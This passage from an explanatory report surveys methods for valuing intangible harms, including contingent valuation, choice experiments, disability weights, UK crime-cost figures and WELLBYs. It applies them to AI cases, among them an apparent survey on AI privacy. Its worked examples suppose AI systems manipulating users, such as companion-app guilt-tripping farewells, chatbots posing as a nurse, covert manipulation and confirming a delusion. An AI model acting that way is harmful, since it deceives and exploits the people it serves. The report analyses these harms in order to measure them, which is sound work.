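| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 6.7 points | 16% |
| No training use | $2.97 | 3.1 points | 16% |

Price was the main reason for another 38% of choices. Participants valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks they considered non-sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. The value of avoiding training use rose from $2.42 to $4.35, while the value of avoiding sponsored answers stayed flat. This pattern suggests that participants answered attentively, since it is more embarrassing to have a stranger read about your rash than your recipe request.

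Zou, who works for the company Profound, weighted the sample to match the ages and education of American AI users, so the results don't cover people whom privacy worries have kept away from AI assistants. When estimating the values, Zou also excluded answers in which people chose neither plan.

To turn $11.20 a month into a weight for one incident, the assessor needs to know how often participants assumed incidents happen. Suppose a user has 100 conversations a month. If the user assumes that staff read all of them, $11.20 a month is about 11 cents per conversation read. If the user assumes that staff read only one, it is $11.20 for that conversation. Unless the survey states how often staff read conversations, each participant will assume a different frequency, and the assessor won't know what it was.

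### What Walmart workers would give up for dignity

Dube, Naidu and Reich (2022), in *Power and Dignity in the Low-Wage Labor Market*, applied similar reasoning to dignity. They first drew on interviews with 87 Walmart workers, who kept returning to the same subjects: good and bad supervisors, relations with coworkers, and how far they could express themselves. The survey then described dignity through four statements:

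- You have the opportunity to express yourself at work.
- You can rely on your coworkers for help.
- Your supervisor treats you with respect.
- Your supervisor treats everyone fairly.

The researchers recruited Walmart workers through targeted Facebook advertisements. Between November 2019 and April 2020, they collected 10,211 surveys with 22,137 responses to hypothetical job offers. Each offer had a random wage close to the worker's current one and random levels of dignity, paid time off, commuting time and other features. Workers could say they would quit to take the offer, ask Walmart for a raise or do nothing.

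As in the choice model above, dividing a feature's effect on quitting by the wage's effect gives the feature's value. Moving from the lowest to the highest level on all four statements was worth as much as a 20% raise. A change of one standard deviation, a typical difference between workers' current jobs, was worth 6% to 8% of wages. At the sample's average wage of $13.54 an hour, a 20% raise is about $2.71 an hour, or $5,400 over a full-time year of 2,000 hours.

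People might click through such a survey without thinking, so the researchers repeated the analysis in several ways. They used only each worker's first offer, dropped people who finished unusually fast or slowly, and looked separately at those who had written a substantial answer to an open question. Workers still valued dignity in every analysis, and those in a similar survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, valued it at least as much.

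In another check, based on real behaviour, workers who said they would quit could click a link to actual job listings in their area at the wage they had been offered. Few did, but clicks rose by very roughly 2% for each 1% increase in the wage. Stated quitting rose by about 2.9% for the same increase, and the estimate for clicks is too imprecise to rule out that figure. The test supports what workers said about wages but does not directly check what they said about dignity.

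The sample resembled Walmart's workforce in age and pay but had more white workers (77% against 53%) and more women (73% against 54%). The four statements also cover more than dignitary harm. Helpful coworkers, for example, make a job easier as well as more dignified, so part of the 20% may be the value of practical help.

By this estimate, if software that supervises warehouse staff lowered their dignity by one standard deviation, the harm would be worth 6% to 8% of each worker's pay. The estimate suits lasting conditions like this better than a single insult from a chatbot, because it comes from workers comparing whole jobs.

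### Separating the intangible harm from the money

The price people put on avoiding human review of their conversations may partly reflect worries about tangible harms, such as being fired after an employer reads a conversation. An assessor who has already counted lost jobs elsewhere would then count them twice. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, designed an experiment with 610 people to separate tangible from intangible harms.

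Participants chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and one worth 35 coins that an AI had personalised using their data. Fifty coins were worth a dollar in real money. If they chose personalisation, their data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then charge them 30 coins more. A comparison group also handed over data, but a lottery unrelated to privacy decided whether they paid the extra 30 coins. Because the financial risk was the same, any difference between the two groups' choices should reflect the intangible harm of a leak.

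The researchers told half the participants that the probability of the extra charge was 30%, and the other half only that it was between 10% and 50%. The table shows how many chose personalisation.

| What could trigger the extra charge | Probability known | Probability uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | About 50% | 56% |
| Leak of preferences, such as attitude to risk | About 50% | 42% |
| Leak of age, gender and income range | About 50% | 34% |

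The threat of a leak of personal details made no visible difference when the probability was known, but when it was uncertain, the share of people deterred was 22 percentage points higher than with the lottery. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain this, because it didn't deter the lottery group.

These results show that some intangible harm exists, but not how large it is. With a known leak probability of 30%, the personalised basket was worth an average of 35 − (0.3 × 30), or 26 coins, compared with 20 for the standard basket. For someone who judged the money only by its average, the leak risk would have to feel worse than losing 6 coins, or 12 cents, to change the choice. But when the probability was uncertain, a pessimist who assumed 50% would expect 35 − (0.5 × 30), or 20 coins, from the personalised basket. The two baskets would then be worth the same, so even a slight dislike of leaks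 would change the choice.

Participants could also bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. People who had chosen personalisation bid 17.7 coins on average, although the label could never save them more than 15. The lottery group, which bid to avoid another lottery, offered about as much, so the overpayment can't be a measure of privacy harm, though Erlei and colleagues read it as strong demand for certainty about privacy. Better evidence of privacy harm is that people raised their bids by about 3 to 4 coins after learning that their data had leaked, while people who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs.

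Manipulation interferes with a person's own decision, so an assessor of process harm would want to know how much people value making the decision itself. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a way to measure this value separately from any practical benefit. Suppose someone is equally happy to make a choice that will earn them $10 or to let another person make it and earn them $12. The $2 difference is the intrinsic value they place on deciding. Most participants valued the right to decide beyond what it helped them gain.

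This supports the view that losing control of a decision can be a harm even if the outcome is no worse. It is less clear that the value people place on control would extend to avoiding manipulation. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), based on experiments in France and Japan, confirmed that people value control and tested three possible reasons: independence from others, power over others and self-reliance. Only self-reliance was significant. Being manipulated seems closer to losing independence, and people in these experiments did not measurably pay to keep their independence.

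### Paying to keep privacy and being paid to lose it

Willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) can differ greatly for the same thing. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 a month to allow access to it. WTA was therefore 16 times WTP, while studies of other goods often find a ratio of about 2. For a service with a million users, the same loss of privacy would come to $60 million a year using WTP and $960 million using WTA.

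Part of the gap is reasonable. People can't pay more than they have, but they can demand any amount. Carson adds that economic theory predicts a large gap when a loss is imposed on people and money buys no good substitute, which is plausibly true of dignity. Psychologists also find that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The gap also appears in real markets, so surveys alone don't explain it. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, found it in a field experiment on personal data, where people's valuations also depended on the order in which they saw the options.

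The questions also assume different rights. Asking users what they would pay a companion app to stop guilt-tripping them assumes that the company has a right to manipulate them, while asking what they would accept to allow it assumes that they have a right not to be manipulated. Arrow and colleagues considered willingness to accept the correct measure for damage that has already happened, but recommended willingness to pay because people tend to name unrealistically high sums when asked about compensation. An assessor who follows that advice will probably underestimate the harm, and should label the figure as a likely underestimate.

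Choice experiments can hide the difference between what people would pay to protect their data and what they would accept to give it away, because they produce a single figure. A draft of *What Is Privacy Worth?* makes this criticism of a 2007 study that valued protection of personal information on websites at $30.49 to $44.62. The same objection applies to Zou's $11.20.

### Answers that ignore the size of the harm

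People should usually pay more to prevent a harm that is a hundred times larger, though perhaps not a hundred times more. In a study that Arrow and colleagues call "very striking", Desvousges and co-workers asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. The average was as high for 2,000 birds as for 20,000 or 200,000. If that average were $50, each bird would be worth 2.5 cents to the group asked about 2,000 birds and 0.025 cents to the group asked about 200,000.

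The wording may have contributed, because the researchers described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, and people may have regarded both as small. Critics suspect instead that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, a feeling that is much the same however many birds the cause saves.

An assessor would face this problem when asking the public to value a year of manipulative farewells. The earlier estimates for one companion app ranged from 5.7 million to 50 million farewells a year. If people offered the same sum to prevent either number, dividing it by the number of farewells would give a value per farewell almost nine times higher under the low estimate. Asking users to value one farewell avoids the large numbers, but few people can say whether twenty minutes of mild guilt is worth two cents or twenty cents.

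Valuing harms one at a time creates a related problem. Someone might offer $50 to prevent one oil spill without considering how many other causes deserve $50. A household that did the same for each of the 24 AI risks in the Delphi study described earlier would offer $1,200 in total. Carson replies that values should depend on the order in which things are valued, since a person who has already paid for one has less left for the next. That is sound economics, but it means a weight from a survey about guilt trips alone may be too high for an assessment that covers many harms.

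### Hypothetical money

People often promise more in a survey than they actually pay. In Montana, Duffield and Patterson asked one group whether they would donate to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawned, and gave another group the chance to donate on the spot. People in the first group were more likely to promise a donation than people in the second were to make one, but the amounts promised and given were similar. In a study of ordinary strawberries, survey answers overstated how many people would buy at a given price by up to 50%.

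Suppose 40% of users say they would pay $10 a year for an app that never guilt-trips them, but only 25% would actually pay. The survey average would be $4 per user, while actual payments would average $2.50. A researcher could multiply later survey results by 0.625, but Arrow and colleagues doubted that any such mechanical correction would work in general.

Only 18% of Zou's participants had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection, although their choices implied that they valued avoiding human review at more than $130 a year. This gap is hard to interpret. It might be hypothetical bias, but about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and people may not pay for protection they don't know they lack.

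Poe and Vossler (2009), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, describe a newer approach to the problem that focuses on whether people believe their answers could have consequences. Carson argues that if people think the government may act on a survey and make them pay, a yes-or-no question gives them the same reason to be truthful as a real ballot. A survey by a regulator considering a rule for companion apps could meet that condition, but an academic survey about an imaginary app probably wouldn't.

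### Protest answers and unequal incomes

Some people refuse to name a price even though they care about the harm, and their answer looks the same as that of someone who sees no harm. They may think the proposed plan won't work, object to new taxes, or believe the company responsible should pay. Others object to pricing dignity at all.

Suppose a survey asks 100 users what they would pay to stop the guilt-tripping messages. Sixty offer $10 each, 15 offer nothing because the messages don't bother them, and 25 offer nothing in protest.

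| How the researcher treats the protesters | Average value |
|---|---|
| Count them as zero | $6.00 |
| Leave them out | $8.00 |
| Assume they value it at $30 | $13.50 |

The survey provides no basis for preferring any of these choices over the others. Leaving protesters out also makes the remaining sample less representative, since people who feel most strongly about manipulation may be the most likely to protest.

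Income also affects answers, because willingness to pay (WTP) depends on what a person can afford. Economists measure this effect with an elasticity, the percentage by which WTP rises when income rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, someone who earns four times as much would pay twice as much (4^0.5 = 2) to avoid the same humiliation. An assessor who used each person's own WTP would then rate an AI system as less harmful if it humiliated poorer people rather than richer ones.

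The Walmart estimates raise the same issue. When dignity is valued as a percentage of wages, its dollar value rises in proportion to pay, so 20% is $2.71 an hour at the average wage and $10 an hour for someone who earns $50 an hour. Dube and colleagues also found that workers valued respectful treatment by a supervisor more, relative to other offers, when the wage was higher. Low-paid workers may mind disrespect just as much but be unable to give up any income to avoid it.

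An average can also hide the people who place no value on a protection. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia, which compared 11 ethical principles, including dignity, for AI used in medicine, finance and education. Preferences differed by country and by use, so a weight from American users might be wrong for German ones. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. If 47% of users put no value on a protection and the rest value it at $10, the average is $5.30, which describes neither group.

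### The dispute after the *Exxon Valdez*

The state of Alaska's $3 billion estimate, to which Carson contributed, brought these problems into public policy. Exxon saw the results and settled for about that sum, with roughly $2 billion for response and restoration and $1 billion for damages to natural resources. It then held a conference to present research it had sponsored for the case concluding that contingent valuation was unreliable.

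The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US agency that had to write rules for assessing oil spill damage, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow for advice. In its 1993 report, the panel accepted most of the criticisms but not the conclusion. It held that a well-run study could be reliable enough to be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment", meaning that judges and juries should weigh the figure with other evidence, such as expert testimony.

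The panel attached demanding conditions. Researchers should interview a random sample, preferably face to face, and ask people to vote on a specific price. They should remind people of their budgets and of undamaged alternatives, ask why they voted as they did, and choose the more cautious option whenever the design allows. The panel would judge the findings unreliable if answers barely respond to the size of the damage or if many people don't answer.

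Nineteen years later, Hausman (2012) concluded in *Contingent Valuation* that the method had gone from "dubious" to "hopeless". His main objections were that people overstate what they would pay, that WTP and WTA differ too much, and that people ignore the size of the harm when answering. He considered the last problem the hardest to solve. He thought people have no stable preferences about such things and are often "inventing their answers on the fly". He would give the studies "zero weight in public decision-making" until researchers solve these problems, and leave decisions to experts and the political process. The OECD quotes his view that "no number" is still better than one from contingent valuation.

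Carson answers that a harm left out of a cost-benefit analysis is still valued, at zero, while an outright ban treats it as if no benefit could outweigh it. He also points out that people behave inconsistently when they spend real money. *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* (2016) develops this argument with examples from both surveys and actual choices. In *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), Haab, Interis and colleagues accuse Hausman of reviewing the research selectively, though they don't regard the debate as settled in the method's favour.

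Both sides had some stake, since Carson had worked on Alaska's study and Hausman had edited the volume from Exxon's conference. Carson's point about zeros is strong for AI assessments, which routinely omit indignity. But the fact that people are also inconsistent in markets is a weak defence of a particular survey figure. If people would pay the same to prevent 5.7 million guilt trips as to prevent 50 million, the survey can't supply a weight per guilt trip.

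### Which problems better design can reduce

Good design can reduce some of these failures much more than others.

| Problem | What a researcher can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap between WTP and WTA | Ask separate groups each question and report both | Someone must decide which right users have |
| Answers that ignore size | Give separate groups different sizes, and discard the results if answers don't differ sensibly | The test detects the failure but may not cure it |
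| Hypothetical bias | Make the survey count towards a real decision, or use real money for small harms | Ethics and cost rule out real stakes for serious harms |
| Protest answers | Ask why people refused, and offer a choice of products instead of a fee to the wrongdoer | The protesters' own values are still unknown |
| Dependence on income | Apply one average value to everyone | The average still reflects who could afford to pay |

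Careful design also takes a lot of work. The questionnaire for the Alaska study ran to 39 pages, with another 24 pages of maps, photographs, cards and figures, and it had to describe a plan that people would find credible. Part of the plan was for tugs to escort tankers. The Coast Guard later adopted a version of it, and the tugs have since had to take control of at least four tankers. A survey on manipulation would need to describe an equally credible way to stop manipulation.

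Describing the harm is harder still, because people can't put a price on something they never notice. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which about half the participants didn't notice the advertisements in a chatbot's answers, even when the researchers had labelled them. Yet participants called the practice manipulative once they learned of it. Manipulation may also have changed the preferences that a survey records.

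Arrow and colleagues' most useful suggestion for AI came from market research, where surveys predict relative demand better than absolute demand. The panel proposed that the government establish values for a few standard oil spills. In later surveys, people could then say whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent "Standard Spill A".

For AI, the standard cases might be one guilt-tripping farewell, one message read by a stranger, and one false accusation of fraud. People could compare a new harm with each case. They might find it easier to say that posing as a nurse is about 50 times as bad as the guilt trip than to put a price on either. If the guilt trip is valued at 10 cents, posing as a nurse is valued at $5. An error in the 10 cents wouldn't change the ratio between the two harms, but it would distort any comparison with a billing error or the cost of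 a fix.

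## Severity weights from health, crime and wellbeing research

Health researchers have built a cardinal severity scale by asking people to compare illnesses and injuries. The UK government uses that scale to value the fear and depression that follow a crime. The government also has another scale based on life satisfaction. Neither scale requires anyone to price a harm, although the government attaches a monetary value afterwards.

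### Choosing the healthier of two people

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. Its researchers give every condition a disability weight between 0 (no loss of health) and 1 (a loss equivalent to death). According to *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, they first described each condition in everyday language, in 35 words or fewer. They then showed pairs of descriptions to members of the public in nine countries, including Bangladesh and the United States, and to people who took part online. Participants chose which of the two people described was healthier.

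A single answer only ranks two conditions. To estimate how far apart they are, researchers look at how often people disagree. If nearly everyone makes the same choice, the conditions are probably far apart, and if the answers split evenly, they are about equally bad. A statistical method called probit regression turns these shares into distances:

Share who consider A healthier than B = Φ(severity of B − severity of A)

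Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve. A gap of 0 gives a share of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84%, and a gap of 2 gives 98%. So if 84% consider A healthier than B, and 84% consider B healthier than C, the model predicts that 98% will consider A healthier than C.

These distances have no natural zero or unit, so the researchers use another type of question to compare them with death. Participants choose between a programme that saves lives and one that prevents a non-fatal illness in more people. If they judge preventing 10,000 lifelong cases of an illness to be as good as preventing 1,000 deaths, each case counts as a tenth of a death and the illness has a weight of 0.1.

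Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues published updated weights in 2015. Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, a report for the UK Home Office (the interior ministry), use these four among others:

| Condition | Disability weight |
|---|---|
| Mild anxiety | 0.030 |
| Broken rib | 0.103 |
| Moderate anxiety | 0.133 |
| Mild episode of depression | 0.145 |

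A year of mild depression is therefore nearly five times as bad as a year of mild anxiety and equivalent to losing 53 days of full health.

Salomon and colleagues found that the weights are sensitive to the wording researchers use to describe a condition, and one condition's weight rose from 0.369 in the 2010 study to 0.589 in the 2013 one. Describing a condition as temporary rather than permanent made almost no difference to its weight (the correlation was 0.981), so an assessor has to multiply by duration separately.

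People in different countries rank health conditions in much the same order but agree less closely on the size of the weights. In the 2010 study, each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or more, except in Bangladesh (0.75). *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* notes that researchers have debated whether this shows that people in different settings judge health alike. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries* reports that when 37,318 people in Japan answered similar questions, their weights correlated highly with the global ones, but 55 of 226 differed by more than a factor of two.

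An assessor could borrow this method for AI by describing two chatbot users and asking who was treated worse. Placing the answers on a scale that includes death would be harder. Saeri and colleagues, who ran the Delphi study of AI risks, ask how many deaths are equivalent to "Systematic voter suppression and undermining of democratic institutions" but do not give an answer. For slight harms, a milder reference point, such as a broken rib, would probably produce more thoughtful answers.

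### Emotional harm after a crime

The Home Office uses disability weights to estimate what crime costs its victims. Haslam and colleagues calculate the average harm from each injury or emotional effect as follows:

Average harm = share of victims affected × loss of quality of life × duration in years × £70,000

The loss of quality of life is the disability weight, and £70,000 is the government's value for a year in full health. The calculation for fraud, a crime based on deception, has three parts:

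| Effect | Victims affected | Loss of quality of life | Duration | Cost to a person affected | Average per fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 7% | 3.0% | 15 months | £2,620 | £183 |
| Depression | 4% | 14.5% | 2 months | £1,700 | £68 |
| Anxiety or panic attacks | 8% | 13.3% | 2 months | £1,550 | £124 |

The total is £375. The published figure is £360, and the difference probably comes from rounding in the percentages.

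Fear is the mildest of the three effects but makes up about half the total, because Haslam and colleagues, citing a 1994 study, assume that it lasts for 15 months. If fear lasted two months, the total would fall to £217. Duration matters even more when they compare types of crime. They give anxiety the same weight after a violent crime but assume that it lasts for three years, which raises its cost from £1,550 to £27,520. An assessor valuing the anxiety of someone deceived by a chatbot would need evidence of how long it lasts, and without that evidence could be wrong by a factor of almost 18.

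For non-violent crimes, the Home Office used to ask victims how much money would compensate them. Haslam and colleagues think this approach may be biased because people may misjudge the long-term emotional effects. The new method relies on victims' reports of how they felt, which are easier for them to give, but researchers still have to decide how bad each feeling is and how long it lasts.

The figure for fraud has already risen. *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026) puts emotional harm at £613 per incident, and the Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026) directs users to this newer estimate. Both reports use the same formula and the same £70,000, so the increase probably comes from changes in the shares of victims affected or the assumed durations.

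Cornwell and Watkins could value only fear, depression and anxiety, so they expect their figure to be too low. Haslam and colleagues leave out shock, which they expect to be brief and mild. Neither report puts a value on humiliation. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to pose as a woman in love and tricks a man out of £20. If he feels foolish and ashamed, but not frightened, anxious or depressed, the method counts his emotional harm as zero.

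### Points of life satisfaction

A life satisfaction scale can register shame if the shame lowers a person's overall view of their life. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains that the UK's Office for National Statistics asks people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and they answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). A one-point change for one person for one year is a wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. According to the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*, officials convert WELLBYs to money at £13,000 each.

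That value is the middle of a range from £10,000 to £16,000. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* states that the lower end is meant to match the government's value for a year in full health. At £10,000 a point, a healthy year worth £70,000 equals seven points of satisfaction for a year. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the upper end comes from evidence on how income affects life satisfaction. If people need a large rise in income to become one point more satisfied, a point must be worth a lot of money to them. The conversion therefore depends on what people can buy with extra income, even though the scale does not measure money.

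CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, gives the central value as £15,920 in 2024 prices. According to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update its wellbeing guidance, and the Chancellor pointed to the 2021 version and announced no revision.

To value a short dip, an assessor multiplies its size by the fraction of a year it lasts and by £13,000:

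| Dip in life satisfaction | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One point for a week | 1 × 1/52 × £13,000 | £250 |
| Half a point for a day | 0.5 × 1/365 × £13,000 | £18 |
| One point for 20 minutes | 1 × 20/525,600 × £13,000 | 49p |

By this arithmetic, a guilt trip that lowered a user's life satisfaction by one point for 20 minutes would count as 49p of harm, several times the ten cents in earlier examples. But the survey question is about life as a whole, and few people would rate their life a point lower because a chatbot made them feel guilty. The Office for National Statistics also asks how happy and how anxious people felt yesterday. A bad evening would probably change those answers more, but the £13,000 applies only to life satisfaction.

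An assessor should not add a WELLBY estimate to a health estimate for the same harm, because this can count the harm twice. Depression, for example, lowers life satisfaction as well as health. The two methods may also give different values. If a healthy year is valued at £70,000, a year of mild depression costs £10,150. The WELLBY method would give the same figure only if the depression lowered life satisfaction by about 0.8 points.

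### Rating online harms in eight countries

Researchers can also ask people to rate harms directly, including wrongs that no health survey covers. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of content, from clickbait to images of child exploitation. For each of 33 kinds, participants named the fine they would impose on the person who posted it and the sum Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers averaged the two sums to measure severity. Participants also rated how upsetting each kind was on a five-point scale.

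The type of scale greatly affected how far apart the harms seemed. The table shows the American results for the mildest and most severe kinds of content.

| Measure | Clickbait | Child exploitation images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How upsetting (five-point scale) | 2.48 | 4.68 | 1.9 |
| Fine and removal spending (rescaled) | 17,453 | 258,633 | 14.8 |

In every country, severity measured in money rose roughly exponentially with rank, by 1.5% to 3% for each place, so the gaps between neighbouring harms were wider near the top of the list. If AI harms follow a similar pattern, an assessor who uses equal steps from 1 to 5 will understate the worst ones.

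However, the ratio of 14.8 is not a reliable severity weight. Participants, like jurors, had no upper limit on the fines they could set, and they entered amounts as high as 10¹⁷ dollars. Jiang and colleagues capped the highest answers and rescaled each person's responses to run from 0 to 550,000. Rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between a person's ratings but not the ratios, although Jiang and colleagues believed that it preserved the relationships between them. For example, fines of $100, $200 and $300 become 0, 275,000 and 550,000. The highest fine is one and a half times the middle one before rescaling and twice the middle one afterwards.

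The correlation between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Clickbait ranked last or second to last in all eight countries, and content that harmed children generally ranked high. The countries disagreed most about harms in the middle of the rankings. Depictions of self-injury, for instance, ranked 45 places higher in one country than in another. Intimate images shared without consent, probably the closest item to a sexual deepfake, ranked as relatively severe in Egypt but relatively mild in Brazil and the United States. Each harm received only about 100 ratings per country, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

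Vei and colleagues expect people to agree on the order of AI harms even if they disagree about how much worse one harm is than another. That seems reasonable for their example, in which financial loss falls between minor inconvenience and bodily harm. The Facebook results suggest that people agree less on the order of moderately severe harms, which could include many intangible ones.

Raters' own circumstances may also influence their answers. In a study of online harassment in several countries, people with little trust in others or in the safety of their neighbourhood tended to perceive more harm, according to the University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment*.

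### Ratings of AI harms

Surveys about AI have used similar methods, but not yet to weigh the harm a chatbot does to its user. *PluriHarms* (2026) asked people to rate how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Its example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and its example for 100 was a request for help with trafficking children. Raters disagreed more about requests of intermediate to high harm than about milder ones.

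If child trafficking scores 100, a rater who gives a guilt trip 1, the lowest whole number above zero, implies that trafficking is only 100 times as bad. A survey of minor harms would need a milder example at the top of its scale, or no upper limit.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports a survey in which members of the US public compared pairs of statements about AI. The researchers ranked each fear by how often people chose it over the others. People were choosing what mattered most to them, so a fear could rank high because it seemed likely, even if each instance would be mild. The ranking also lacks an anchor such as death or a broken rib, so it has no zero point for measuring severity.

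### Wrongs that the victim never notices

A person who never learns that a chatbot manipulated them may have no symptoms, no fear and no drop in life satisfaction. Disability weights measure lost health, and HM Treasury's guidance begins its definition of wellbeing with "Wellbeing is about how people feel." Under the health, crime and wellbeing methods, the direct harm to the 3,000 people in the housing-plan example would therefore count as zero until the newspaper exposed the scheme.

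The Home Office's figures have the same gap. Cornwell and Watkins acknowledge that the figures may miss people who don't know they have been defrauded. An investigator might still trace the money these victims lost, but covert manipulation may leave no such evidence.

Measures of life satisfaction can count a wrong as a benefit. If a chatbot makes someone happier by confirming a delusion, an assessor using WELLBYs would record a gain, at least until the delusion caused trouble.

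Ratings by other people avoid this problem because the raters know about the manipulation even when the victim does not. They could also place process harm on a health scale. Suppose people compare descriptions of covert manipulation and illness, and judge one case to be as bad as two months of mild anxiety. The harm would then be valued at about £350 (0.03 × 2/12 × £70,000). But raters, like victims, may overlook less obvious harms, and Jiang and colleagues warn against treating the content their participants rated lowest as unimportant.

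An assessor can also leave the wrong unpriced. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's general guide to appraising policies, instructs officials to express effects in money where they can, in other numbers where they can't, and otherwise in words. Under that rule, an assessment could report 10,000 manipulated users next to the monetary total, though someone would still have to decide how much they should count.

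### Very small effects on many people

Government analysts already add up modest harms across large numbers of people. Haslam and colleagues estimate that England and Wales had 3,675,000 frauds against individuals in 2019–20. The emotional harm, at £360 per fraud, came to £1.32 billion. The harm to the victims of that year's 673 homicides, at about £2.2 million each, came to £1.51 billion.

WELLBYs add up in the same way. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) describes the classical utilitarian approach, in which every person counts equally and every point on the scale is equally valuable. Under this approach, 26,280 people who each lose one point for 20 minutes suffer as much in total as one person who loses a point for a year.

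Suppose a companion app sends a regular user 75 guilt-tripping messages a year, as in the earlier example, and each lowers their satisfaction by one point for 20 minutes. Averaged over the year, the loss is 0.00285 points, valued at £37. For a million users, that is £37 million a year. However, effects this small are hard to measure.

To find out whether the loss is real, a researcher could compare users of this app with users of one that says goodbye politely. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

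People per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If people's answers have a standard deviation of two points, detecting a difference of 0.00285 points would take nearly 8 million people per group. Even a study with 10,000 people per group could reliably detect only differences of 0.08 points or more, and a 0.08-point difference is worth £1,040 per user per year. A finding of "no significant effect" would therefore not rule out a substantial harm.

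Slight harms can also be recorded as zero when samples are small. Haslam and colleagues value the emotional harm of theft from businesses at £0 because none of the victims in their data reported fear, depression or anxiety. With 9.6 million such thefts a year, an average harm of £1 would have added £9.6 million. Disability weights are also less precise for the mildest conditions. The lowest Japanese weight, for mild anaemia, was 0.004, with an uncertainty interval from 0.001 to 0.009. If a healthy year is valued at £70,000, that interval runs from £70 to £630 for each year with the condition.

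Measuring feelings immediately after a message would require far fewer people. If guilt lowers a momentary rating by one point, and those ratings also have a standard deviation of two, 64 people per group could detect the drop. The researcher would then need to know how long the feeling lasted. If it faded after 5 minutes instead of 20, the yearly harm per user would fall from £37 to £9.

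## Whether dignity should be given a price

All of these methods produce a number, usually a sum of money. Some lawyers and philosophers think a price is the wrong way to account for dignity, however carefully researchers estimate it. The dispute has practical consequences in the United States, because federal agencies must normally show that the benefits of a major rule justify its costs, and protecting dignity seldom has an obvious price.

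### What the US rules allow

Executive Order 13563, which President Obama signed in January 2011, directs agencies to quantify costs and benefits as accurately as possible. It also allows them to consider values that are "difficult or impossible to quantify", including equity, fairness and human dignity, and to discuss those values in words. Sunstein (2014) notes in *The Limits of Quantification* that the reference to human dignity was entirely new in this setting. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, so he is partly assessing decisions made during his own tenure.

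Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, report that the order was still in force under President Trump, after the president who signed it had left office. The Biden administration later tried to answer critics of cost-benefit analysis by changing how the government reviews rules. Silverman (2025), in *The Biden Administration's Initiative to Modernize Regulatory Review*, thinks insufficient theory hampered that effort. In January 2025 Trump ordered the White House budget office to withdraw its 2023 guidance to agencies and restore the 2003 version, known as Circular A-4.

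The 2003 circular directs agencies to use professional judgement about important effects they can't price, and to calculate how large those effects would have to be to change the result (break-even analysis). Neither the order nor the circular requires a price for dignity or rules one out.

### Describing dignity without pricing it

In *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, Bayefsky argues against pricing dignity, but she sees the appeal of making agencies turn a "squishy" idea into a concrete number, since they couldn't then justify an expensive rule just by invoking an abstract concept. Concern about such rules is reasonable because the 2011 order doesn't limit how much dignity may count. In *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, the law professor Posner reads the order as implicitly allowing agencies to issue rules that fail a formal cost-benefit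 test.

Bayefsky's alternative is "qualitative specificity", which means explaining concretely what dignity involves in the case at hand. A 2010 Justice Department rule on toilets for wheelchair users is an example. As Sunstein quotes it, the department explained that wheelchair users learn to move onto a toilet from the side, and that if the room allows this, they often don't need another person's help with "among the most private of activities". A reader can check each of those claims, which would be impossible if the department had said only that the rule promoted dignity.

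An assessor could describe an AI hiring tool in the same way, reporting that it marked applicants down for attending a women's college, that nobody told them, and that they could not challenge the result. A total of $1 million for "dignitary harm" would hide these details. It could stand for a million people who were slightly embarrassed or ten who were badly degraded. A description can also specify whether the harm is a loss of social rank or a denial of equal worth, two meanings of dignity that a single price would merge.

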